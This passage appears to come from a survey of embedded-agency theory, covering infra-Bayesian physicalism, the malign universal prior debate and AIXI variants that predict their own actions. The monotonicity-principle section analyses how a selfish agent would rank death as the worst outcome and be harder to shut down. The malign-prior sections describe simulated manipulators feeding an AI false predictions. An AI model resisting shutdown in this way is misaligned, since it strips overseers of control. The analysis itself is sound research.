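$$\mathrm{Loss}(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[L(y,\alpha)\big]$$

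where $L$ is the agent's loss function and $\theta$ ranges over the members of $B$ that give weight only to cases in which $G$ follows $\pi$ on every real memory. This defines the outcome of each option without giving the agent an action channel, which is what Soares's test on location and options asks for. The agent considers different outputs of a program that appears in its model of the world, and the model determines what else would change.

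In 2021 Kosoy and Appel described the fair counterfactual as tentative. They had proved only that it ignores what a policy would do in situations that its own earlier actions rule out. Kosoy told Filan that a theorem about learning might show that if an agent can do an experiment to find out which universe it is in, without adding to its loss, then its loss will be the same as if it had known from the start. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved any bound of this kind.

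### Physicalist intelligence

So far the source code $G$ has stayed fixed while the policy varied. A real program has only one policy, and Kosoy and Appel also wanted to score the program itself. Let $G^*$ be the policy that $G$ actually follows, and let $\xi$ be a baseline distribution from which one draws policies at random. The physicalist intelligence of $G$ is

$$g(G)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\mathrm{Loss}(\pi)\le \mathrm{Loss}(G^*)\big]$$

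A program scores 10 if one in 1,024 random policies does at least as well as its own, and 1 if half of them do. The score measures how unlikely a random policy is to match the agent's, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's rewards over many environments.

The program's own policy always counts among those that do at least as well, so $g$ can't exceed $-\log_2\xi(G^*)$. If $\xi$ favors simple policies, a policy simple enough to have a weight of 1/1,024 scores at most 10, even if it is perfect. A high score therefore requires a policy that performs well and is unlikely to be drawn from $\xi$ by chance.

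The theory has no exact counterpart of AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable and so has no finite source code for the agent to look for in the world. Kosoy and Appel expect that once the theory covers unlimited time, programs with arbitrarily high finite scores will exist. Such a program could obtain its own source code and search through policies until it found one close enough to the best.

This is the sort of scoring formula that Soares wanted in 2015, although it measures success at acting rather than predicting. Its value depends on the prior, the baseline and the loss function, all of which someone still has to choose, just as someone had to choose $\rho$ for Orseau and Ring's measure.

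### Goals about computations

The loss function depends on the outputs of programs ($y$) and on which facts about them are manifest ($\alpha$). It doesn't depend directly on the physical state. Kosoy and Appel rejected that option because each hypothesis has its own set of physical states. The agent would need a rule for translating quantum fields, for example, into the terms of its goal, and this would bring back the bridge rules they wanted to remove.

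A selfish goal refers to the agent's own program. Kosoy's example is an agent that wants the universe to run its source code with the experience of a nice bath and tasty food as input. For goals about other things, the loss function refers to programs that simulate those things.

Kosoy and Appel work this out for an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life, John Conway's cellular automaton. Each cell of the grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbors. Its state after 10 steps therefore depends on the starting states of the $21\times21=441$ cells centered on it. The relevant programs take such a patch as input and compute the later state of its center cell.

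A partial history $h$ of the grid counts as real if it includes the earlier cells that determine each later one and if the manifest facts confirm every step of the computation. If $\ell$ is the loss for a complete history of the grid, the agent's loss is

$$L(\alpha)=\min_{h\ \text{real}}\;\;\max_{g\ \text{extending}\ h}\;\ell(g)$$

The maximum is the loss if everything that nobody has computed turns out as badly as possible. The minimum is then taken over the partial histories that the universe contains, so the agent is scored on the best one. A history can begin from any starting arrangement, so the agent can reduce its loss by building a computer and simulating a grid full of gliders.

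A goal about diamonds works in a similar way. The designer first chooses a theory of physics that can define diamond, such as a classical theory, which defines it by its chemical properties, or a quantum theory, which defines it by its molecular structure. These definitions may agree in our universe but differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. They treat the theory as a more complicated cellular automaton and use Knightian uncertainty for anything it leaves out. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. Kosoy and Appel didn't know how to handle a theory of physics that involves chance.

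The method avoids Soares's problem of finding carbon atoms inside an unfamiliar model of the world, because the agent only needs to know whether its hypothesis makes the outputs of certain programs manifest. But it also changes the goal. Kosoy accepts that on this view there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it, so an accurate simulation of a diamond is worth as much as a diamond, which would not suit someone who needs diamonds for a drill. If the designer's theory of physics is only roughly right, a real diamond counts only if its behavior still depends on the outputs of that theory's programs.

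Filan made a similar point by comparing a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical world with a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss function could hardly distinguish the two.

### Recovering the Cartesian theory

A theory that assumes no boundary between agent and environment should still give the right answers when such a boundary exists. Kosoy and Appel tested this by translating the hypotheses of ordinary infra-Bayesianism into physicalist ones. An ordinary hypothesis $W$ assigns each policy a set of distributions over complete sequences of actions and observations.

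The translation treats policies as the computational universes and complete sequences as the physical states. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its policy, and $W$ connects the policy to what happens. In the two-room example, this gives 32 computational universes and 8 physical states.

Applied to the translated hypothesis, the bridge transform makes the agent's decisions manifest on exactly the histories that occur. For a selfish agent with loss function $\ell$, Kosoy and Appel prove that

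$$\mathrm{Loss}(\pi)=\max_{\mu\in W(\pi)}\mathbb E_\mu[\ell]$$

The right-hand side is the loss that the Cartesian theory assigns to the same policy, so the agent ranks its policies as it would under that theory. The paper also proves a similar result for an agent with a computer, provided that the programs it can run on that computer are independent of its decisions.

The physicalist and Cartesian theories no longer agree when a predictor simulates the agent. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor may run $G$ on the history in which the coin lands heads, even though it landed tails. The simulation makes $G$'s decision manifest, so a selfish physicalist agent can incur the simulated history's loss. The Cartesian theory counts only the history that actually occurs. Kosoy and Appel expect that a non-selfish loss function could remove the discrepancy.

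These theorems show that the new theory is at least as general as the old one in ordinary cases. They don't cover cases where the two theories are supposed to differ, such as a robot that can damage its own circuit board.

All of the 2021 definitions also assume finite sets of programs, physical states, actions and observations, and a fixed last time step. Kosoy and Appel regarded this as a simplification and had already begun to remove it, but some properties change when the sets are infinite. For example, a small change in a hypothesis makes only a small change in its bridge transform when there are finitely many physical states, but this can fail when there are infinitely many. Suppose a program sets a dial, with output 0 putting the pointer at 0 and output 1 putting it at $1/n$. For every $n$, the two positions differ and the universe runs the program. In the limit as $n$ grows, the positions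 coincide and the program need not be running.

The physical states in these definitions are also classical. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later applied the bridge transform to a toy quantum world to work out which copies of an agent exist there after the agent makes a measurement. The paper describes the underlying framework as "still somewhat tentative".

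## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: its claimed advantages and its costs

Kosoy and Appel claim that a physicalist agent reasons better than a Cartesian one in four ways. Its hypotheses are simpler because they need no bridge rules. It doesn't expect physics to change when its camera is covered. It can count its own existence as evidence, and it is less likely to believe that a manipulator is simulating it. Kosoy and Appel argued for these advantages in 2021 but didn't prove any of them. Most of the claims compare the complexity of hypotheses, and they hadn't yet defined the simplicity prior needed to calculate the difference.

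### Bridge rules and the cost of learning them

A Cartesian hypothesis needs bridge rules as well as the laws of physics, to read the agent's camera and turn its decisions into motor movements. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits than the laws do. A simplicity prior is supposed to reflect our expectation that the world has simple laws, but a Cartesian agent applies it to the laws and the bridge rules together. Describing a bridge to a clump of dust in space is also about as hard as describing one to a robot, so the agent initially considers itself about as likely to be the dust as the robot.

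The obvious reply is that, by Solomonoff's convergence theorem, if the bridge rules take 1,000 bits, they add at most about 1,000 units to the reasoner's total penalty, however long it predicts. That is a small addition for a machine that receives millions of bits a second.

Kosoy and Appel answer that agents that act, or that have limited computing power, can lose much more. Suppose an agent must guess a binary password and gets a reward only for a correct guess. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords, so 10 bits may take about 1,000 tries and 20 bits about a million. Even in ordinary bandit problems, a standard guarantee for Thompson sampling requires time that grows with the square of the agent's initial uncertainty in bits.

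The password example proves that a long description can be hard to learn, but bridge rules may be much easier than passwords. Every camera image is evidence about where the camera is and how it works, whereas a wrong guess gives the agent almost no information about the right password.

A Cartesian agent might also learn to reason like a physicalist, since Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel reply that a hypothesis that imitates a selfish physicalist must include the agent's source code. A highly intelligent agent's code is long, so this hypothesis starts with very little weight, and AIXI has no source code to include. Likewise, an intelligent physicalist gives little weight to dualism. They suggest that measuring complexity relative to the agent's own code might make the two views roughly equivalent. If so, a Cartesian agent could get much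 of the benefit of physicalism by starting with a copy of its own program.

### A towel over the camera

"All pixels are black" is a short description of what a camera shows. A Cartesian hypothesis can therefore use few extra bits to specify that physics works normally until the pixels go black and that something entirely different happens afterwards. If this exception takes 10 bits, the hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of the one without it. No observation before the camera goes black can distinguish the two hypotheses. There are many such exceptions, so the agent is unreasonably uncertain about what will happen if someone covers its camera.

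In a physicalist hypothesis, the agent's camera is a complicated arrangement of particles with no special role. A law that changes when the camera goes dark would have to include a description of the camera. Kosoy and Appel estimate that an exception triggered by the agent seeing black would add about as many bits to the hypothesis as there are in the agent's source code. They give a similar reason for not defining an agent's goals by a translation from physics into everyday objects. With such a translation, it would take few extra bits to add a law that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles if all the paperclips are red.

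This is a good argument, but it depends on the choice of prior. If hypotheses could refer to the agent's source code without a complexity penalty, as in the suggested compromise between dualism and physicalism, the penalty for exceptions tied to what the agent sees might become small again.

The reply about fixed penalties is strong here. Once the camera has gone black and nothing strange has happened, the agent can delete the hypotheses that predicted something strange, and its total penalty for having considered them is small. But the theorem doesn't limit the harm from a decision the agent has to make before the event, especially one it can't undo.

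### One's own existence as evidence

The theory of evolution explains how thinking creatures came to exist, which seems like a reason to believe it. Someone who believes it can also predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent can learn about evolution from fossils, but it can't treat its own existence as evidence for the theory, because all its hypotheses assume that it exists.

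A physicalist hypothesis can describe a universe that never runs the agent's program. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. One guarantees that the universe runs the agent's program with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.01. If the stakes are otherwise equal, the agent's choice of policy makes 90 times as much difference under the first hypothesis. The agent therefore acts as if that hypothesis were 90 times as likely, even though it never updates its prior.

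Hypotheses that predict too many versions of the agent also usually lose influence. If the universe runs the agent's program on every possible history, everything happens whatever the agent chooses, so its choice hardly affects the loss. Kosoy and Appel note that this fails for some loss functions, such as those that depend only on actions.

This advantage follows more directly from the theory than the other three, because a physicalist agent evaluates policies in universes that may not contain it, but Kosoy and Appel didn't prove that it makes the agent learn faster. With enough data, a Solomonoff reasoner would also learn to predict well, so ignoring its own existence would cause a limited number of mistakes.

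### Manipulators in the universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior may be "malign". Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. The inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange for their universe to output the data those people have seen, followed by false predictions when a decision depends on them.

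Such a program could have more weight than the true hypothesis because the true hypothesis must specify which camera on which planet produced the data, while the manipulators can choose whatever output is easiest to describe. In a later defense, Christiano supposed for illustration that only one in $2^{1000}$ ways of reading an output from a universe reads the data from a given camera, while one in $2^{600}$ reads it from the universe's highest-energy events. A civilization that controlled those events would have a 400-bit advantage. It could also concentrate on important decisions, while the true hypothesis would need extra bits to specify this string of data. Even if the civilization had only a 1% chance of making the attempt, it would lose just 7 bits.

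A critic objected that the inhabitants can't know which events in their universe produce its output. If 80 instructions in the underlying machine could each write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are $3^{80}$ possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants guess the right one. Christiano replied that they could ignore the outputs they can't control and write the same message to many of the outputs they can control.

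John Wentworth pointed out that under Solomonoff induction a program loses weight with every false prediction, so with enough data no manipulator can keep its influence in a computable world. This guarantee fails if the world contains the Solomonoff reasoner or depends on its predictions, so Wentworth expected the problem to disappear once researchers had a good theory of embedded reasoning. Christiano answered that manipulators could predict honestly until a decision for which feedback comes too late. He also thought that a version of Solomonoff induction based on reflective oracles would have the same problem. A manipulator with an advantage of 400 bits can absorb about 400 units of extra penalty, and a single irreversible mistake may add only a few. But Christiano doubted that the problem would matter much in realistic cases.

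The blogger nostalgebraist made a more basic objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The inhabitants of a program can influence the universal prior, but they don't know what influence they want, because no program can compute the prior and so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but they can't influence the substitute, because it would favor fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is very slow.

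One commenter replied that people often influence processes they can't reproduce. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will weigh their advice without reproducing the government and all ten experts. nostalgebraist answered that a small error in an approximation can change the result completely. For example, a theory that leaves out the extremely thin layer of slowed air next to an airplane's wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

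Cole Wyeth had also been skeptical, reasoning that if Solomonoff induction gives weight to a simulation hypothesis, perhaps we should too. Conversations with Kosoy, Demski, Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat partly changed Wyeth's mind. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains that Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer, so its attachment to a robot needs an explanation. A simulation run by manipulators would explain it, because they would bother to simulate only places where someone makes decisions. The ordinary hypothesis needs extra bits to distinguish the robot from the inside of a star.

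Wyeth then lists what the manipulation would require. The manipulators' universe must have simple laws, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly and have a great deal of spare computing power. Its inhabitants must care about other universes and may have to coordinate with rival manipulators. The universe they target must be simple enough for them to simulate, and its reasoners must be able to guess what the manipulators want. Moments that are easy to describe also become rarer as time passes, so the hypothesis that manipulators intervene at such a moment slowly loses weight. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

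The argument may not depend much on Solomonoff induction, as David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). Kosoy also thinks that other powerful Cartesian agents would be vulnerable if they favor simple hypotheses and can reason about which universes contain simulators. Nobody has proved whether the manipulators would succeed. The dispute does reveal a fault in the Cartesian setup, which gives an agent no reason to expect that it runs on hardware and so makes that fact look like a coincidence.

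### How much protection physicalism offers

Kosoy and Appel claim that physicalism removes the enormous advantage that simpler bridge rules gave manipulators over the true hypothesis, though not that it rules manipulators out. An agent could then use cautious methods, such as acting only when all its plausible hypotheses agree. Christiano noted that such methods require the true hypothesis to be within about 30 bits (a factor of a billion) of the malign ones, and doubted that embedding the agent in its world would achieve this. Kosoy replied that without bridge rules, only the laws of physics remain to be explained, and a simulation usually explains them no better. If simulators did explain something, such as the exact value of a physical constant, Kosoy thinks it would be rational to believe in them.

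*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), by Jessica Taylor, describes an attack that also works on naturalized induction. Aliens could guess what data humans will give their predictor, then build many predictors that receive the same data followed by a different continuation. Most predictors with that history would then belong to the aliens. Ignoring simulations would not protect humans, because the aliens could use real planets as "zoos", where tiny robots interfere at the right moment. Taylor considered giving more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, but was pessimistic about defining that weight before being able to learn anything.

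Physicalism weakens this attack because it doesn't count copies, so a thousand zoos get no more weight than one. But it can still give weight to a universe that contains a zoo. A commenter on Taylor's post had suggested letting hypotheses refer to the agent's source code with little complexity penalty, so that the true hypothesis would at least have a probability comparable to the malicious ones. Kosoy suspects that two physicalists in the same universe would come to agree, so manipulators couldn't deceive an AI without also affecting its user. In that discussion, Kosoy had neither a proof nor an exact statement of this claim.

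### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can show that a universe must run a program, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason is that a closer look at the world may reveal small features that depend on further computations, which would contradict any earlier conclusion that those computations weren't running.

But this also restricts what the agent can want. The agent judges each policy by its worst case, and it can never rule out that the universe is running a computation it dislikes. Kosoy and Appel prove that every loss function leads to the same decisions as one in which running more computations never increases the loss. They call this requirement the monotonicity principle.

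Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Let $R$ and $G$ here stand for the agent's program running on each of these inputs. The universe may run neither, one or both. Leaving aside what the programs output, the loss function $L$ must satisfy four inequalities:

$$L(\varnothing)\ge L(R),\quad L(\varnothing)\ge L(G),\quad L(R)\ge L(RG),\quad L(G)\ge L(RG)$$

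Having no experience must be at least as bad as anything else, and having both experiences must be at least as good. The agent may still prefer one color to the other. Suppose a designer ignores the inequalities and writes a loss function for an agent that hates the red room and would rather not exist than be in it:

| What the universe runs | Loss as written | Loss the agent acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
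| Neither | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Red room only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green room only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column shows, for each case, the highest written loss among that case and all cases in which the universe runs more computations. The agent can't rule out the red room even when nothing runs, so it no longer prefers nonexistence to the red room.

For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and another copy of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this would make such an agent harder to shut down. An agent with wider concerns must regard the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome, and it can never object to the creation of a separate world, even one full of misery. In the loss functions Kosoy and Appel constructed, the best-off copy alone determines the loss. The principle doesn't require this, and Kosoy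 says that a sum over programs would also be possible.

Most people can imagine a life worse than death or a world worse than no world at all. Kosoy and Appel agree that such preferences seem coherent. In 2021 they offered four responses, starting with the one they found most plausible.

1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution didn't require our ancestors to see their minds as ordinary parts of the universe, and people took centuries to begin doing so. We may need a separate theory of Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe.
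2. The mathematics may be wrong. One could keep only the cases in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis allows, but more detailed descriptions of the world would then no longer fit properly with coarser ones. Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.
3. No agent has died before, so it can't be sure what death is like. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, death is better than the worst case. Someone who prefers death to suffering may simply have a prior that is biased against believing in death.
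4. We could accept the principle, odd consequences included.

The appeal to an afterlife is the least convincing response. A person who would choose a painless death over endless torture needn't expect to experience anything afterwards, so the appeal treats a preference as a belief the person may not hold. Accepting the principle is consistent, but the reason for accepting it is a limit on what the bridge transform can rule out, and that is a poor reason to stop caring whether a new world contains suffering.

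Kosoy and Appel argued that the practical harm might be small. An AI that learned a user's goals and applied the principle would choose wrongly between destruction and something worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It might also create separate worlds to satisfy different users and fail to notice that one user's world contained atrocities against another user. They admitted that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

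### Changes to the theory since 2021

About a year later, Kosoy still called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every known solution required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". Kosoy had found no new problems but had made little progress on the open ones, having spent most of the year on regret bounds for bandits. The theory remained Kosoy's best guess about naturalized induction.

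*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes a version Kosoy later found that does not use the monotonicity principle. Its hypotheses concern program outputs and manifest facts directly, and they must meet a weaker condition. Roughly, if the output of program P determines whether program Q runs, then P must run too, and if two programs are logically equivalent, either both must run or neither.

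Kosoy defined a "conservative" bridge transform to obtain such hypotheses from a theory of physics. The transform starts with the cases in which as few facts as possible are manifest and adds only what the new condition requires. A program runs only if something in the hypothesis requires it to. For the lamp that is green with probability 0.8 or 0.3 depending on a program's output, the original transform allowed any probability from 0.5 to 1 that the machine runs the program, while the conservative transform gives exactly 0.5. Under the conservative transform, the agent that hates the red room can prefer not to exist.

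This is an improvement, because the theory no longer restricts what an agent may value. But Kosoy thinks the old principle is still partly right about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, and this limits the guarantees anyone can prove. An agent that wants to prevent some computation may never be sure it has succeeded.

Kosoy also developed the idea that humans may be Cartesian agents into a proposal for an AI that gives its user a privileged place in the world. Each of the AI's hypotheses includes a rule that picks out the user's actions and observations, so the AI's goals can refer to the user's life without obeying the monotonicity principle. This design brings back the drawback of bridge rules and some exposure to simulation hypotheses. Kosoy argues that this exposure doesn't put the AI at odds with the user, because the user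 would find the same hypotheses convincing.

Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism". "Physicalism" had become misleading, because on this view a theory of physics has no meaning until one adds beliefs about computations.

### What a physicalist agent could learn

Theorems about learning would be the best evidence for the claimed advantages. Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning for such theorems, but it covers beliefs about mathematics, not about the physical world. An agent can't safely test every physical hypothesis, because some tests would destroy it. It can test beliefs about computations by running the computations, if it has enough computing power and running them does no harm.

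The proposed agent has three parts. A learner spends $\tau$ steps running thought experiments on a simulator, which is a general-purpose computer. It then writes a program for a controller, which deals with the outside world. In simplified form, a learning method $\mu^*$ succeeds on a hypothesis $\Theta$ if

$$\sum_{\tau<N}\mathrm{Loss}_\tau(\mu^*)\;\le\;\sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\min_\pi \mathrm{Loss}_\tau(\pi)+p_\tau\,\varepsilon(\Theta,N)\Big)$$

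$\mathrm{Loss}_\tau$ is the loss when training lasts $\tau$ steps, and the minimum is the lowest loss any policy could have achieved from that point. The allowance $\varepsilon$ must shrink to zero as $N$ grows. The factor $p_\tau$ is the highest probability the agent's beliefs allow that a copy of it exists and has followed $\mu^*$ so far. This factor prevents the agent from looking successful merely because it probably doesn't exist. Kosoy stated this criterion as a goal and did not prove that any algorithm achieves it.

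Kosoy also sketched the kind of prior that was missing in 2021. Each hypothesis is a program that can query two oracles, which describe two possible sets of program outputs, and it decides whether the physical world could distinguish between them. It can output yes only if the oracles have given different answers to at least one of its queries. The program also receives random bits, which supply ordinary uncertainty, and bits of unknown origin, which supply Knightian uncertainty. A worked-out prior like this would let researchers calculate whether physicalist hypotheses are simpler than Cartesian ones with bridge rules.

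The definition of learning ignores the side effects of computations on the simulator because, Kosoy argues, an agent that had to worry about every thought experiment couldn't experiment freely enough to learn. But the definition therefore excludes the difficulty in Soares's Heating Up game, where the agent loses the prizes because the calculation that would win them gives off too much heat.

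## AIXI variants that predict their own actions, 2023 to 2025

Infra-Bayesian physicalism replaces most of AIXI's formalism. A smaller change is to drop only the assumption that the agent's actions are free inputs that need no explanation. AIXI predicts its percepts but plans its actions. An agent that predicted both could use what it learns about circuit boards to forecast its own behavior. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers took up this idea, one of Hutter's open questions, and defined three agents that predict both percepts and actions. They found that self-prediction makes it harder to prove that an agent learns to act well.

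### Self-AIXI

Game-playing programs revived the idea of an agent that predicts its own actions. AlphaZero and MuZero search for good moves and then train a neural network to predict what the search will recommend, so that later searches start from a better guess. In 2023, *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, took this approach to its theoretical limit. AIXI plans its whole future at every step and then discards the plan, whereas the paper's agent, Self-AIXI, plans a single step and otherwise relies on a learned model of its own behavior.

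Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture over environments, $\xi$. The other, $\zeta$, is a mixture over policies. Each policy $\pi$ in some class $\mathcal P$ has a starting weight, and when the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, the policies that made $a$ likely gain weight:

$$\omega(\pi\mid ha)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

The agent then acts by the rule

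$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$ is the reward the agent expects if it takes $a$ now and afterwards does whatever $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI instead assumes it will take the best action at every later step.

Choosing the best single action is always at least as good as following the self-model, and the self-model learns from each choice, so the agent can improve gradually. In a task with several steps, the agent can learn that it makes the last choice well, which raises its estimate of the earlier choices that lead there. In experiments with simple approximations of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

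Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's future reward and the most that AIXI could expect shrinks to zero. The proof requires $\mathcal P$ to contain Self-AIXI's own policy, which is the grain of truth problem again, and they left finding such a class to future work. Wyeth and colleagues found one in 2025 using a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. If both mixtures range over programs with access to the oracle, such a program can also compare Self-AIXI's options, so Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class.

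The proof also needs a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". Let $\Delta$ be the agent's shortfall, the difference between the best possible future reward and what its policy will earn. The condition is that, from some time on,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb E\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. The left side is the average shortfall after whichever action leaves the agent worst off, and the right side is based on the average shortfall after the action it actually takes. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the first can exceed the second by at most about 11%. An agent collects plenty of evidence about situations it gets into and little about those it avoids, so it isn't obvious why the two should be so close. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except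 in exotic cases. Two years later, Wyeth and colleagues noted that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

### Joint AIXI: an action becomes evidence

Self-AIXI starts with independent beliefs about itself and its environment. That suits modeling game-playing programs, but an embedded agent's behavior and its surroundings follow the same physical laws. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the more direct approach of applying Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Earlier authors had usually assumed, but not proved, that this approach would fail.

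Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ now assigns a probability to the actions in the history as well as to the percepts. To predict the next percept $e$ after action $a$, the agent conditions on both:

$$\xi^U(e\mid ha)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

Here $\xi_U$ is the universal distribution over complete histories and $w_i$ is the starting weight of hypothesis $i$. The weight $w_i(ha)$ depends on $a$, so hypotheses that assigned the action a high probability gain weight before the agent sees what the action does.

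Suppose there are only two hypotheses, with equal weight:

| Hypothesis | Chance that the agent goes left | Chance of a reward, whichever way it goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Ordinary AIXI expects a reward with probability 0.5 in either direction, so it is indifferent between them. If joint AIXI considers going left, the weight of hypothesis A rises to 0.9, and the probability of a reward becomes $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. If it considers going right, the probability is 0.26. It therefore goes left, although the direction doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis.

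This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. The advice seems sensible when the agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself, because its own choice is good evidence of the copy's, but in the example with left and right it looks like superstition. Ortega's *Universal AI as Imitation* also uses a universal mixture over complete histories but follows the opposite rule, that "actions are interventions, not evidence", so the agent's beliefs change only when the world responds. Under that rule, both directions would again have a 50% chance of a reward.

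### An environment that only copies

Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to data from a computable source. A joint history of actions and percepts may not have such a source, even if the environment is simple, because the agent choosing the actions is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about such actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

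Their test environment could hardly be simpler. The agent sends a bit, and the environment returns the same bit as its reward. Adapting a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they proved that some infinite sequence of actions keeps the joint belief from learning this. For that sequence,

$$\xi^U(a_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\to0$$

The expression is the probability, under the belief, that the environment copies every bit up to turn $t$. In ordinary AIXI this probability has a positive lower bound. If the copying program has a weight of 1/1,024, for example, the probability never falls below 1/1,024, however long the sequence is. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because even a hypothesis that is right about the environment loses weight if it fails to predict the actions.

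The fault can be repaired for environments that involve no chance. Normalizing the universal distribution, which is only a semimeasure, means rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to one:

$$\hat\xi_U(x\mid h)=\frac{\xi_U(x\mid h)}{\sum_{x'}\xi_U(x'\mid h)}$$

With this change, the probability the agent assigns to the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment it can consider, whatever the actions are, as long as the percepts continue.

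Together, the two theorems show that the belief fails in the copying environment because it keeps assigning probability to the sequence ending. If it favored the wrong bit instead, normalization couldn't correct it. For example, at some turn it might give the correct bit a probability of 0.6, the wrong bit 0.001 and an end to the sequence 0.399. Normalization raises the probability of the correct bit to about 0.998.

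This repair has a drawback for naturalized induction. AIXI can represent its own death at least as the end of its percepts, but an agent with a normalized belief can't, because that belief assigns probability 1 at every step to another symbol arriving.

The positive theorem also gives no rate of learning, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They mention another possible belief, formed by turning each joint hypothesis into an environment and then mixing the results. It gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's own belief does, so it doesn't fail in the copying environment. They call it "rather fascinating" but do not develop it.

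Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make it fail. In the proof, an adversary chooses them, and the sequence has to be uncomputable, because a computable one would make the whole history computable and Solomonoff's theorem would apply. In the copying environment, the best policy is to send a 1 every time. If joint AIXI ever settles on this policy, its history is computable and it will learn the rule. It can therefore fail only if it keeps choosing actions in an uncomputable sequence. That seems unlikely in such a simple environment, but nobody has proved that it can't happen. The argument also doesn't cover environments where the best actions are hard to compute.

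### Self-reflective AIXI and the radiation robot

A reflective oracle removes the difficulty. In July 2025 Wyeth combined it with joint prediction in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are oracle programs that generate complete histories, and it chooses

$$\pi_S(h_{<t})=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb E_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\,a\Big]$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the weight of the reward at step $i$. Another oracle program can carry out this rule, so if the environment is an oracle program too, the true source of the history is among the hypotheses. The usual theorems then guarantee that the agent learns to predict what will happen, including what it will do.

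Like Self-AIXI, this agent plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions. Wyeth chose this because it "doesn't assume that we will control all of our future actions". This helps the robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. Suppose a contaminated room is worth 1 if the robot works carefully there and 0 if it misbehaves, and a clean corridor is worth 0.6. Radiation in the room makes the robot misbehave half the time. AIXI values the room at 1 because it plans to work carefully. Self-reflective AIXI learns from earlier visits that it often misbehaves there, so it values the room at 0.5 and goes to the corridor.

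AIXI doesn't learn this from its visits because its hypotheses don't have to explain its own actions. If it chose to lift a barrel and its arm dropped the barrel instead, the action in its history is "drop". AIXI learns from that history only that dropping barrels is bad, which it already knew.

Wyeth and Hutter had earlier devised a patch, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI. At every step, this agent ignores the recorded actions and recalculates from its percepts what it would have chosen at each earlier step. If it can see its arm, its history now shows that it chose to lift the barrel and that the arm dropped it. The radiation has become a regularity in the environment, which AIXI's hypotheses can describe. In symbols, let $f$ be the rule by which choices turn into different actions, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment $\mu$ with that rule built in. Then

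$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{hardened}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

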